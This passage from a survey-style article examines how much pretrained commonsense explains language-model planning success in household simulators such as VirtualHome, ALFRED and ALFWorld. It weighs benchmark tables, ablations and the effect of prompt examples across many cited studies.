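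The similar example may sometimes have contained the answer. The researchers separated the tasks by name, but some names mean almost the same thing. The pool included "Read book" and "Use computer", and the test included "Read" and "Use laptop". All nine steps of GPT-3's translated plan for "Read", starting with a walk to the home office to switch on the light, match a human plan for "Read book" that appears elsewhere in the paper. Song and colleagues' retrieval of similar examples in ALFRED carries the same risk.

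### Preconditions in newer models

Models have improved a great deal since 2022, but smaller ones still have trouble with preconditions. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a VirtualHome test that gives the model an instruction and a structured description of the scene. In published results, 81.3% of plans from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, ran to the end and 71.5% achieved the goal. For Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, the figures were 23.6% and 21.3%.

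Yidou-Weng and colleagues then prevented Llama from writing any action whose preconditions didn't hold. The share of plans that ran rose to 97.7%, and the share that achieved the goal rose to 90.4%. The second figure is weak evidence about Llama's own knowledge, because the system also steered the plan towards the goal.

Their results on another set of 100 household tasks separate the effects of format and preconditions more clearly. Llama 3.1 8B completed none of these tasks, and only 1% of its plans ran. Forcing the model to use the correct format left that figure at 1%. When the system also enforced preconditions and goals, every plan ran and 47% of the tasks succeeded. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also looked at ProgPrompt, an earlier method in which the model writes its plan as a short computer program. Of 100 ProgPrompt plans, 60 failed when the agent tried to pick something up and 21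 when it tried to put something into a container. These failures happened because the agent's hands were already full, the object was out of reach or the container was closed.

Stating a precondition in the prompt may not be enough for a small model to complete most tasks. In *Structured Self-Consistency*, Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026) told two 7-billion-parameter models that the character must be next to an object before using it. With ordinary decoding, the models completed only 14.43% and 32.46% of VirtualHome tasks.

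The best models of late 2026 do far better. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 157 planning tasks from several simulators. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 70.1%. Only eight tasks were solved by all ten models, and seven of those came from VirtualHome, which described the scene in symbols. Results varied more between models on household tasks that they had to see through a camera. These agents could act, observe the result and try again, so their scores don't show how good a plan they would write in a single attempt, as GPT-3 had to.

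### Working out what the user wants

As with SaliTrap's questions, a model can know a fact and still leave it out of a plan. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TaskGround* with 400 indirect requests in simulated homes. In one, the user is about to make a sandwich and drink some water at the dining table, and asks the robot to get the area ready. To succeed, the robot must clean the table, the counter and a cup, although the user never mentions a cup. The model receives a description of the whole house, about 84,300 tokens long in VirtualHome, and must write the full list of actions.

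When Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 directly, it succeeded on 14% of the VirtualHome tasks that they scored only by final state. In the sandwich task, it wiped the surfaces but didn't wash the cup. In another, it tried to pick up bread without opening the freezer that held it. GPT-5 got both tasks right but succeeded on only 45.5% overall.

In TaskGround, Li and colleagues' own method, the model first picks the relevant objects from a short inventory of the house, then lists the goals in order, such as a clean cup. Fixed rules add goals the model may have omitted, such as closing the dishwasher before switching it on. An ordinary program then turns the goals into actions, adding steps such as opening the freezer if necessary. With this method, the success rate rose to 57% for GPT-4.1 and 73.5% for GPT-5.

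Knowledge already in GPT-4.1 can't explain its whole 43-point gain, because people wrote the rules about dishwashers and the program takes care of many preconditions. But when Li and colleagues ran the method without the household rules, GPT-4.1 still improved a great deal by listing goals instead of writing actions. This suggests that it could often identify the user's goals but failed to follow them when it also had to write the actions.

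The length of the scene description matters less for strong models than for weak ones. Li and colleagues gave some models the shortened description but had them write their own actions, and counted how many of the individual goals they met:

| Model | Whole house, own actions | Shortened scene, own actions | Full TaskGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.0% | 43.8% | 79.3% |

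Removing the clutter added only about 4 points for GPT-5 but almost 26 for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba. Both models gained more from the later stages, but those stages include the hand-written help.

### Taking helpful details out of the instruction

If a model fills gaps with commonsense, it should still succeed when the user leaves out something obvious. *VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,303 pairs of instructions based on ALFRED. Each pair has an original and a shorter version, and three people had to agree independently that both described the same task. For example, "pick up the knife, cut the bread" became "cut the bread".

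The shorter versions lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 49.12% to 39.52%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that can process images, fell from 43.51% to 28.40%. Both models therefore relied on details that people considered unnecessary.

The effect also depended on the type of detail removed. Cutting hints such as the knife lowered success by more than a third, from 39.13% to 23.91%. Leaving out an object's location, such as "from the fridge" in "take the cup from the fridge", lowered success by less than a quarter, from 61.87% to 47.67%. The smaller drop fits the idea that models know where people keep things, although an agent that can look around may also find the cup without that knowledge.

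Not all of this is a failure of commonsense. Another pair shortens "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread". Many people would use a toaster, but ALFRED heats food in a microwave, so the longer instruction gives information about the simulator as well as the kitchen. The agents also worked from images, so some may have picked the wrong object because they misread the scene.

Qu and colleagues then told the Qwen model to focus on the target object and its final state, and not to assume anything the user hadn't specified. Its success rate on the shorter versions rose back to about 35%, but its success rate on the originals fell to 39.98%. Like the feasibility hint in SaliTrap, the added instruction contained no household facts, so some of the initial loss on the shorter versions must have come from how the model used its knowledge.

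Qu and colleagues also report that larger models lose a bigger share of their success rate when details are removed. The Qwen model with 3 billion parameters lost 4.2% of its success rate, while the one with 72 billion lost 34.7%. But the smaller model's success rate was only 1.9% to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

### Limits that nobody mentions

An instruction can also be clear but unwise to follow literally because of the state of the room. Someone told to put a cloth in a drawer will probably wash it first if it is dirty. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) built the DynAfford benchmark around such cases in *ADAPT*. They took ALFRED-style tasks and changed the starting state of some objects without changing the instruction. A microwave might be in use, a pan already used or a cloth dirty.

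The agents did very badly. The table gives success rates in rooms that the agents hadn't seen in training.

| Agent | Ordinary objects | Objects with an unstated limit |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Planner (Song and colleagues) | 4.77% | 0.00% |
| FILM | 16.73% | 1.82% |
| CAPEAM | 37.05% | 1.41% |

Of the three, only LLM-Planner relies on a large language model for its plans. Its fall to zero is weak evidence about commonsense, because it rarely succeeded even with ordinary objects. CAPEAM's result is more informative about the benchmark. Chen and colleagues gave it the correct subgoals for the original task, and it failed because it kept following them. It spent 797 steps on one microwave task, turning back and forth after the door wouldn't open.

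Chen and colleagues' remedy, a module called ADAPT, compares the camera image with pictures of the same kind of object in usable and unusable states. If the object seems unusable, a language model suggests what to do, such as waiting for the microwave or washing the cloth, and the agent then returns to its original plan. With ADAPT, FILM's success rate on the changed tasks rose from 1.82% to 10.75%, and CAPEAM's from 1.41% to 3.65%. The researchers also had to add a "wait" action, because without one an agent couldn't deliberately wait for the microwave, regardless of what it knew about microwaves.

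To find out what limited the agents, Chen and colleagues compared the module with hand-written rules that read each object's true state from the simulator. In this comparison, where success rates were higher throughout, CAPEAM alone succeeded in 6.15% of tasks, CAPEAM with ADAPT in 27.69% and with the hand-written rules in 46.15%. They conclude that the main difficulty is recognising an object's state from the image, rather than deciding what to do about it. The rules may also have been better at choosing a remedy, so the comparison doesn't establish this. Another test supports their conclusion. When GPT-4o replaced the module's image checker, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the job, CAPEAM's success rate on the changed tasks in unfamiliar rooms was 1.41%, the same as without the module.

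## Planning in ALFRED from a hundred examples or fewer

ALFRED has 21,023 training examples, so researchers can measure how many fewer are needed with a pretrained language model. The first experiments measured only planning accuracy, without a simulated agent.

### From 11 examples to 7,793

Jansen split ALFRED's training instructions into new training and test sets. He fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (325 million parameters) on 7,793 instructions or a fraction of them. Logeswaran and colleagues instead put 11 to 33 examples in the prompt of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, without changing its weights. To compare the two methods, they ignored the steps that only move the agent and required an exact match on the rest.

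| Planner | Worked examples | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 77 | 5.07% |
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 779 | 41.92% |
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 1,948 | 53.80% |
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 7,793 | 61.00% |
| GPT-J, prompted | 11 | 44.02% |
| GPT-J, prompted | 22 | 47.80% |
| GPT-J, prompted | 33 | 49.63% |

With 11 examples, GPT-J did slightly better than GPT-2 Medium with 779. GPT-J's prompt had room for only about 44 examples, so it was not possible to add thousands more to match the fully trained model's performance.

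The table's comparison of GPT-J with GPT-2 Medium is rougher than it looks. Logeswaran and colleagues describe GPT-J's scores as results on Jansen's test set, but the same three figures appear in their results for ALFRED's validation tasks in familiar rooms. The two models were therefore probably tested on different instructions, though both sets come from rooms in the training data. GPT-J also has 18 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium, and the system allowed it to write only valid subgoals. GPT-2 XL, which is more similar to GPT-2 Medium and has 1.5 billion parameters, scored 29.88% with 11 examples under the same rules.

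GPT-J's scores also depend on a re-ranking step. The model first proposes ten plans. For each plan h and instruction τ, the system then computes

score(h) = ½ log p(h | τ) + ½ log p(τ | h)

The first term measures how likely the plan is given the instruction, and the second measures how likely the instruction is given the plan. The second term corrects for the model's tendency to repeat words from its examples. In the martini glass task described earlier, this tendency led the model to favor a plan ending in the sink. An instruction that mentions a table is less likely given such a plan, so the second term lowers that plan's score.

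With 11 examples, re-ranking raised GPT-J's score from 30.12% to 44.02%. Re-ranking added no household facts, so the 14-point gain came from choosing better among plans the model could already produce. The correct plan was among GPT-J's ten proposals 64% of the time.

Jansen's results also leave open how much pretraining contributed. He trained a second network with pretrained word vectors but no other language pretraining. With the full training set, it matched 51.6% of plans under a lenient scoring rule that excluded the first step, compared with 58.2% for GPT-2. Pretraining on whole texts therefore added less than 7 points when examples were plentiful. With 1% of the data, GPT-2 scored 8% by the same rule, which led Jansen to suggest that it was drawing on existing knowledge of everyday tasks. But he didn't report how the other network did with 1% of the data, so the suggestion remained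 untested.

### How LLM-Planner works

Song and colleagues connected a prompted language model to an agent that moves through ALFRED's rooms. They chose 100 of the 21,023 training examples, making sure that all seven task types were represented. Their system, LLM-Planner, then works as follows:

1. BERT turns every instruction into a vector. The system finds the nine examples whose instructions are closest to the new one.
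2. It builds a prompt from a list of eight allowed actions, the nine examples and the new instruction. In one version of the test, the prompt also includes step-by-step instructions, which people wrote while watching a demonstration of the task.
3. GPT-3 writes a high-level plan. The system slightly raises the probability of words that name allowed actions and objects, and favours objects the agent has seen.
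4. A low-level controller carries out the plan. Song and colleagues took the controller and the object detector from HLSM, an earlier ALFRED system.
5. If an action fails or a subgoal takes too long, GPT-3 receives a list of the completed subgoals and the objects seen so far. It then writes a new plan for the rest of the task.

Song and colleagues illustrate the last step with the instruction "Cook a potato and put it into the recycle bin." The agent can't find a potato but has seen a fridge, so GPT-3 sends it to the fridge. They attribute this choice to commonsense knowledge.

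The sample prompt for the potato task suggests a simpler explanation for the trip to the fridge. It includes a worked example for "Put a heated egg in the sink", in which the agent goes to the fridge, opens it and takes out the egg. GPT-3 could have copied these steps and replaced the egg with a potato. Later in the task, the agent can't find a recycle bin, and GPT-3 chooses a garbage can from the list of visible objects. This choice requires knowledge of what the words mean, but very little knowledge of housework.

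### Results with a hundred examples

The table shows success rates on ALFRED's test tasks in unfamiliar rooms. FILM, another earlier system, fills in plan templates written by hand.

| System | Training examples | With step-by-step instructions | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Planner | 100 | 16.42% | 13.41% |
| HLSM, retrained | 100 | 0.61% | not reported |
| FILM, retrained | 100 | 0.20% | not reported |
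| HLSM | 21,023 | 20.27% | 16.29% |
| FILM | 21,023 | 27.80% | 24.46% |

Song and colleagues list HLSM's 20.27% as a goal-only result. The table instead follows *Multi-Modal Grounded Planning and Efficient Replanning For Learning Embodied Agents* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2025), which lists it under step-by-step instructions. Under that classification, LLM-Planner reached about four fifths of HLSM's success rate in both settings.

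Song and colleagues also measured how success changed with the number of examples, using validation tasks in unfamiliar rooms:

| Training examples | LLM-Planner | HLSM |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.06% | 0.00% |
| 100 | 15.36% | 0.00% |
| 500 | 16.59% | 0.37% |
| 1,000 | 16.46% | 1.59% |
| 10,000 | 16.83% | 9.51% |
| 21,023 | 17.80% | 18.28% |

LLM-Planner did slightly better with 50 examples than HLSM did with 10,000. This is strong evidence that something in GPT-3's pretraining can replace many ALFRED examples, though the curve can't show what it is. HLSM's last score on the curve needs some caution because it equals the model's published goal-only result, whereas Song and colleagues gave HLSM step-by-step instructions when they retrained it on small samples.

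LLM-Planner gained only 2.44 points when its pool of examples grew from 100 to 21,023. One reason is that each GPT-3 prompt includes at most nine examples, so a larger pool only provides closer matches. The other reason is the controller.

### How the controller limits success

To find out where the failures came from, Song and colleagues replaced each half of the system with a perfect version, again using validation tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

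| Planner | Controller | Success |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Planner | HLSM | 15.36% |
| Perfect | HLSM | 24.27% |
| LLM-Planner without re-planning | Perfect | 42.68% |
| LLM-Planner | Perfect | 47.32% |

The perfect controller was given the exact outline and position of every object and could teleport. With HLSM's ordinary controller, even perfect plans succeeded only about 24% of the time, so the flat part of LLM-Planner's learning curve is weak evidence about whether its plans were still improving. HLSM's rise to 18.28% took it most of the way to that ceiling.

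Planning accuracy, the share of plans that match the reference, gives a clearer view. With step-by-step instructions and no re-planning, LLM-Planner's accuracy was 43.24%. This is very close to its 42.68% success rate with the perfect controller, as one would expect if plans that match the reference nearly always work and the others nearly always fail.

Logeswaran and colleagues found a similar limit. They used the same HLSM controller to carry out GPT-J's plans in familiar rooms, where it succeeded 37.2% of the time with perfect plans and 19.8% with GPT-J's. GPT-J's rate rose to 23.9% after the agent attempted 1,000 more instructions and a second model learned from the outcomes which plans suited which rooms. HLSM's own planner, trained on the full data, reached 29.6%.

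### What the similar examples contributed

Song and colleagues tested how much the choice of examples matters by using each of the 100 in turn as the new task and choosing examples from the other 99. Planning accuracy was 40.59% with the nine most similar examples and 17.48% with nine random ones. Raising the probabilities of allowed words mattered much less, as accuracy fell only to 38.10% without it. With random examples and no raised probabilities, accuracy was 13.43%.

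GPT-3 had the same household knowledge in every condition, but it produced fewer than half as many correct plans when the examples were random as when they were similar to the task. Nine random plans would still show the model the notation and, if the seven task types are equally common, would include at least one plan of the right type about three times out of four. The similar examples must have supplied something more, such as several plans of the right type or a plan involving the same object or destination.

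This counts against a simple version of the commonsense explanation, in which the examples supply only a format for knowledge GPT-3 gained in pretraining. It doesn't show that GPT-3 was merely copying, because an exact match requires following ALFRED's conventions, such as closing the microwave after taking the egg out. A sensible plan that left the door open would score zero. Song and colleagues didn't measure how often plans based on random examples succeeded in the simulator. Experiments in ALFWorld test the effect of similarity more directly.

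Logeswaran and colleagues' results suggest that retrieval matters less when the examples cover every kind of task. They also chose examples at random, but included at least one for each of 11 subtypes. GPT-J, which is much smaller than GPT-3, matched 44% of plans with only 11 examples. Its job was easier than LLM-Planner's because it didn't have to plan the agent's movements and could write "heat in microwave" as a single subgoal, whereas LLM-Planner had to write out each use of the door and the power switch.

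### What the step-by-step instructions contributed

Without re-planning, LLM-Planner's planning accuracy rose from 28.67% to 43.24% in unfamiliar rooms and from 27.45% to 39.87% in familiar rooms when it received step-by-step instructions. If GPT-3 already knew how to carry out the tasks, these instructions should have made little difference.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Grounded Planning for Embodied Tasks with Language Models*, argue that agents given these instructions don't need to plan, since people have already done it for them. On that view, LLM-Planner's 13.41% success rate with the goal alone is a better measure of its knowledge than the more prominent 16.42%.

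However, step-by-step instructions also contain facts that commonsense knowledge can't provide, such as which side of the stove the teapot is on in a particular room. Such facts made a large difference in Jansen's results, where GPT-2 matched 26.1% of plans from the task instruction alone but 58.2% when it was also given the first step, which usually takes the agent to the first object.

Lin and colleagues tested this by giving models a table of every object in the room and its position. They scored the models' plans, written in ordinary English, from 0 to 1 for how well the key actions matched a human plan. The table raised the score in unfamiliar rooms from 0.25 to 0.46 for BART-base, a small pretrained model fine-tuned on the full data. The larger BART-large improved only from 0.41 to 0.44 with the table, but reached 0.65 when it also wrote the plan one step at a time. GPT-J, with a few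 examples in its prompt, scored 0.36. The low scores without a table therefore partly reflect missing information about the room.

Knowledge of where people keep food should help LLM-Planner most when it re-plans. On the test tasks in unfamiliar rooms, re-planning raised success from 11.58% to 13.41% with the goal alone, and from 15.83% to 16.42% with step-by-step instructions. With the perfect controller, the gain on validation tasks was 4.64 points. Part of these modest gains probably came from matching names, as with the recycle bin.

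Song and colleagues also adapted SayCan, a planner that uses a language model to rank every available action instead of writing a plan. Their version used GPT-3 and retrieved examples the same way as LLM-Planner. It also had a complete list of the objects in the room, but it succeeded in only 9.88% of validation tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 15.36% for LLM-Planner. Because both planners used GPT-3, the knowledge stored in the model can't explain that difference.

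### Were the retrained systems a fair comparison?

HLSM and FILM almost never succeeded after training on 100 examples, while LLM-Planner had a success rate of 16.42%. But Song and colleagues used the 100 examples to choose the wording of LLM-Planner's prompt and the number of examples in it, whereas they trained HLSM and FILM with the settings that the systems' developers had chosen for the full data. They did help HLSM and FILM in one respect, by including step-by-step instructions in their training.

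Better settings might have helped the older systems a little, but a third system, CAPEAM, also scored only 0.20% in unfamiliar rooms when Kim and colleagues retrained it on 100 examples. The repeated failure suggests a problem with this kind of system.

The problem may lie in FILM's design. Five copies of BERT read the instruction and identify the task type, the objects and destination, and whether anything needs slicing. FILM inserts their answers into a template for that type of task. Because BERT is pretrained, the comparison with LLM-Planner is between two systems that both use pretrained models.

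The templates also contain the procedure. A person wrote into the heating template that an egg goes into the microwave before the sink, so FILM doesn't have to learn that. It does have to learn from the 100 examples which words in an instruction refer to which of ALFRED's objects. ALFRED has 115 object types, so a hundred examples will contain many of them once or not at all. A classifier is unlikely to choose an object that was missing from its training examples, while GPT-3 can copy the word "potato" from the instruction.

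Much of the gap between FILM and LLM-Planner therefore probably comes from understanding instructions and being able to name any object. A more informative comparison would keep FILM's templates and have GPT-3 fill in the blanks. If that system matched LLM-Planner, GPT-3's knowledge of household procedures would not be needed to explain the result.

The older systems also let us fill in a rough version of the invented table from the first section. *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) lists a version of LLM-Planner without labelled examples that succeeded in 6.54% of goal-only test tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

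| Planner | No labelled examples | 100 labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| HLSM's own | 0% (assumed) | 0.61% |
| GPT-3 | 6.54% | 13.41% |

GPT-3 accounts for 6.54 of the 13.41 points (49%) if it is added before the examples, and 12.80 points (95%) if it is added after them. The retrained HLSM had step-by-step instructions and the other two didn't, so 95% may be slightly too low. Both percentages cover every difference between GPT-3 and HLSM's planner, including GPT-3's command of English. The share due to household knowledge must be smaller, but it can't be calculated from these numbers.

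### Better systems with the same hundred examples

Kim and colleagues' system, FLARE, also uses 100 examples and puts nine in each prompt. It chooses these nine by comparing the instruction and the agent's view of the room with those in the examples. If the agent can't find an object, FLARE replaces it with the object seen so far whose name is closest in meaning. In one plan, it changed a nonexistent "StatueStep" to a shelf. This replacement doesn't use a large language model.

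FLARE completed 40.88% of test tasks in unfamiliar rooms when given step-by-step instructions, and 32.57% when given only the goal. Kim and colleagues also compared four language models. The table shows success on test tasks with step-by-step instructions and planning accuracy on validation tasks without re-planning, all in unfamiliar rooms.

| Language model | FLARE, success | FLARE, planning accuracy | LLM-Planner, planning accuracy |
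|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 17.79% | 22.29% | near 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.04% | 33.62% | 7.06% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.79% | 55.66% | 31.67% |
| GPT-4 | 40.88% | 67.48% | 30.12% |

FLARE's results fit the idea that models with more knowledge plan better, although the stronger models are also better at following examples. LLM-Planner's results fit it less well, because GPT-4's plans were no more accurate than GPT-3.5's, even though GPT-4 surely had at least as much knowledge of kitchens. Something in LLM-Planner's prompt or notation seems to have kept GPT-4 from using that knowledge.

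The notation may explain the difference in planning accuracy between FLARE and LLM-Planner. FLARE writes "Pickup, Apple, CounterTop" as a single step, while LLM-Planner needs one subgoal for going to the object and another for picking it up. Shorter plans leave fewer chances for error, which would raise FLARE's planning accuracy even if its language model contained no extra knowledge.

FLARE's two new components explain little of its improvement over LLM-Planner. With GPT-3.5, success fell from 31.79% to 30.35% when Kim and colleagues chose examples by instruction alone, and to 30.28% when they removed object replacement. Without either component, success was still 28.58%, about 12 points above LLM-Planner. That is also higher than the 24.27% that HLSM's controller achieved on the validation tasks when given perfect plans, so much of the improvement must have come from a better controller.

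*Hindsight Planner* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept HLSM's controller, which makes its result easier to interpret. It scored 18.77% in unfamiliar rooms and 25.51% in familiar ones. The agent practises in the training rooms, and the system collects its failed attempts. A language model then extends each attempt with steps that would correct it. For example, if the agent left a washed pan in the coffee machine with the tap still running, the added steps turn off the tap and move the pan to the dining table.

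For each new task, one copy of the planner gets correct examples and another gets the repaired mistakes. Each suggests a next step, and a third prompt selects the better one. With this method, a few-shot system outperformed HLSM's fully trained planner in unfamiliar rooms, where HLSM scored 16.29% when given only the goal. But practice gave the system information that wasn't in the original examples, so the improvement isn't evidence that the language model contained more knowledge from the start.

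### Planning without labelled examples

AtomTree uses no labelled ALFRED examples and receives only the goal, yet it succeeded in 41.20% of test tasks in unfamiliar rooms. FLARE, which also received only the goal but used 100 examples, succeeded in 32.57%. AtomTree's result supports the commonsense explanation better than LLM-Planner's does, because AtomTree can't retrieve a plan for a similar task.

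Still, AtomTree's prompt contains general rules and a few examples that show the model how to make and format its decisions. *FlowPlan* (2025), another ALFRED planner described as zero-shot, likewise has one example in its prompt. AtomTree's list of actions also includes HeatObject, CoolObject and CleanObject, so planning doesn't require knowledge of how to operate a microwave.

At each step, AtomTree's language model, DeepSeek-V3, either carries out one action or breaks the current goal into smaller goals. Zhai and colleagues started with a simple version that chose one action at a time, then added the other parts one by one. The success rates are for validation tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

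| System | Success |
|---|---|
| One action at a time | 14.01% |
| With goals broken into smaller goals | 24.73% |
| With a memory as well | 40.19% |
| With re-planning after failures as well | 42.39% |

All four versions used the same language model, and the success rate tripled because the system around it changed. The memory is only a list of the objects seen and the actions tried, but it added more than 15 points. Without it, an agent that had just washed a lettuce would have no record of doing so and might wash it again when told to put "the washed lettuce" in the fridge.

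The scores of 14.01% and 42.39% are therefore both poor measures of DeepSeek-V3's knowledge of housework. Much of the procedure must have come from the model, since there were no labelled plans to take it from. But most of that knowledge was of little use until the system kept track of the task.

Zhai and colleagues also examined FLARE's failures in familiar rooms. For tasks whose correct plans had up to seven steps, 38.9% of the failures were planning errors, and almost as many were errors in handling objects. For longer tasks, planning errors made up 68.7% of the failures. Perfect plans would have added only about 9 points to LLM-Planner's success rate, but now that controllers are better, planning is the main obstacle on long tasks.

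### The best ALFRED results in 2026

Systems trained on all of ALFRED's data are still ahead on its standard test. *ESCAPE* (Qian et al., 2026) reports success rates in unfamiliar rooms of 60.79% with step-by-step instructions and 56.04% with the goal alone, well below people's 91%.

ESCAPE can plan without a large language model. It takes its instruction-processing module from FILM and improves how the system maps the room and decides how to move through it. When Qian and colleagues stopped the system from retrieving and updating its map, success on validation tasks in unfamiliar rooms fell from 61.27% to 27.16%. A system with thousands of examples and a set of templates therefore doesn't need commonsense from a large language model to score high on ALFRED.

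*RePlan-Bot* (2026) shows how much a language model can add to such a system. It uses a language model to check template-based plans for missing steps. In one task, which required putting a chilled tomato in the microwave, the agent without this check kept pushing the tomato against the closed door. The full system reached 47.61% in unfamiliar rooms with step-by-step instructions. Removing only the check lowered this by 2.87 points, to 44.74%, and removing only the language model's guesses about where to search lowered it by 1.70 points. The check also corrects object names, so even the 2.87-point drop isn't all due to missing household knowledge.

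These figures don't show how well the strongest language models of late 2026 would do on the standard test. Huang and colleagues tested such models, but they mixed ALFRED tasks with tasks from other simulators. Researchers often test newer models on EB-ALFRED, a variant with ready-made actions. According to *RoboAgent* (2026), agents in EB-ALFRED can use a "find" action to approach any object, and the tests take place in rooms from ALFRED's training data. This removes most of the searching, so agents have much less need to know where people keep things.

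*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) lists a success rate of 67.2% on EB-ALFRED for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Claude completed 68% of the benchmark's basic tasks and 68% of a separate set labelled "Common Sense", so any extra commonsense that the second set requires does not explain its failures.

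## Changing the worked examples in ALFWorld

In ALFRED, LLM-Planner wrote more than twice as many correct plans when its worked examples resembled the new task. ALFWorld, ALFRED's text version, makes it easier to find out why. It has no camera or low-level controller that could fail, so an experimenter can change only the examples and measure the effect on the success rate. Each worked example is a full record of one task, with the instruction, every command the agent typed and the simulator's responses.

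### Fine-tuning on 42 examples

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, Micheli and Fleuret (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on 42 of ALFWorld's 3,553 training examples. The model received no list of valid commands and had to generate each one correctly. Micheli and Fleuret then ran it in the simulator and trained it further on its successful attempts. The table gives success rates in percent. BUTLER is the agent Shridhar and colleagues built for ALFWorld, with no language pretraining except word vectors.

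| Agent | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms, instructions in people's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTLER, 50,000 training episodes | 40 | 37 | not reported |
| GPT-2, 42 examples | 47 | 40 | 22 |
| GPT-2, 42 examples and practice | 69 | 60 | 37 |
| GPT-2, 3,553 examples | 91 | 95 | 57 |

GPT-2 trained on 42 examples roughly matched BUTLER, given that GPT-2's scores varied by up to 9 points (one standard deviation) between training runs. Something in its pretraining therefore substituted for many examples. But GPT-2 still failed most tasks in unfamiliar rooms until it had practised or been trained on more examples.

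Micheli and Fleuret believe that the first few dozen examples teach the model ALFWorld's grammar and a basic sense of the game. In an early test that supports this, they tried a smaller GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on transcripts of many text games. It couldn't produce valid ALFWorld commands, so whatever it knew about kitchens didn't help.

The last column shows that even the fully trained model depended on familiar wording. Its success fell from 95% on template instructions like "put a hot apple in fridge" to 57% on instructions written by people, like "warm up apple to put in fridge", although some of these may also have been vaguer.

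### Two examples of the right kind

Prompting can work without fine-tuning. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had the model write short "thoughts" between its commands. They annotated three training tasks for each of ALFWorld's six task types, and each prompt contained two of the three for the new task's type. The prompt for a heating task, for example, included two complete records of someone heating something.

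The thoughts in the examples break the goal into steps, track progress and suggest where to look. In one example, the agent has to put a spray bottle on the toilet. Its thoughts list likely places to find the bottle, including the cabinets, countertop and sink, and the agent then checks them one by one.

Yao and colleagues tested Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, prompting it with each of the six ordered pairs that can be made from three examples. Success averaged 57% and ranged from 48% to 71%, so the choice and order of two examples of the same type could change success by 23 percentage points. The best prompt without thoughts reached 45%. GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) scored 78.4% with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM.

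Yao and colleagues thought ALFWorld was well suited to pretrained commonsense about where people keep things. When they limited the thoughts to the current goal and subgoal, the best prompt scored 53% instead of 71%. This change removed both the guesses about locations and the thoughts that noted when a subgoal was finished, so the 18-point drop can't all be attributed to losing commonsense guesses.

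### Editing the examples one part at a time

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested which parts of these prompts matter. They published an expanded version as Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* In each test, they edited only the worked examples. The model, the new tasks and the simulator stayed the same. The edits were:

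- **No thoughts.** The examples contain only commands and replies.
- **Thoughts at the start.** All the advice comes before the first command.
- **Uninformative thoughts.** The advice becomes a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step.
- **Failed commands.** The examples include two commands that the simulator rejects.
- **Synonyms.** The examples use other names for 36 objects and places, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet" and "oven" for "microwave". The new task and the simulator keep the original names.
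- **Other destination.** The examples are of the same type, but the object goes to a different place and the agent repeats some pointless actions.
- **Other task types.** One or both examples come from a different type of task. In another version, the prompt has six examples, one of each type.

The table gives success rates in percent from the 2025 version.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (0613) | Claude 3 Opus |
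|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Uninformative thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed commands | 43.3 | 47 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50 |
| Other destination | 30 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Six examples, one per type | 32 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 50 |
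| One of another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20 | 60 |
| Both of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The GPT-3.5 models attempted all 134 tasks, but GPT-4 and Claude attempted only 60 to save money. With 60 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The standard score for GPT-3.5 Instruct is also uncertain, since Verma and colleagues reported it as 44.7% in 2024.

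The content of the thoughts mattered little for the GPT models. GPT-4 did best with no thoughts, and both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did slightly better with the stock phrase than with real advice. Claude's score, by contrast, fell from 56.6% to 30%. These results don't count against stored commonsense. If a model already has information about where people keep spray bottles, removing it from the examples should do little harm.

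When the examples used synonyms, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost stopped succeeding, while GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude barely changed. All of these models must have learned that a cupboard is a cabinet. A plausible explanation is that some of them copied "cupboard" or "oven" from the examples into their own commands, which the simulator would have rejected.

Changing the task type had the largest effect. When both examples came from another type, every model's success rate fell below 10%. An older version of GPT-4 fell from 23.3% to zero. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models succeed in these experiments because the examples closely resemble the new task, and that they are retrieving and adapting a solution from the prompt instead of reasoning.

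### Copying or missing commands?

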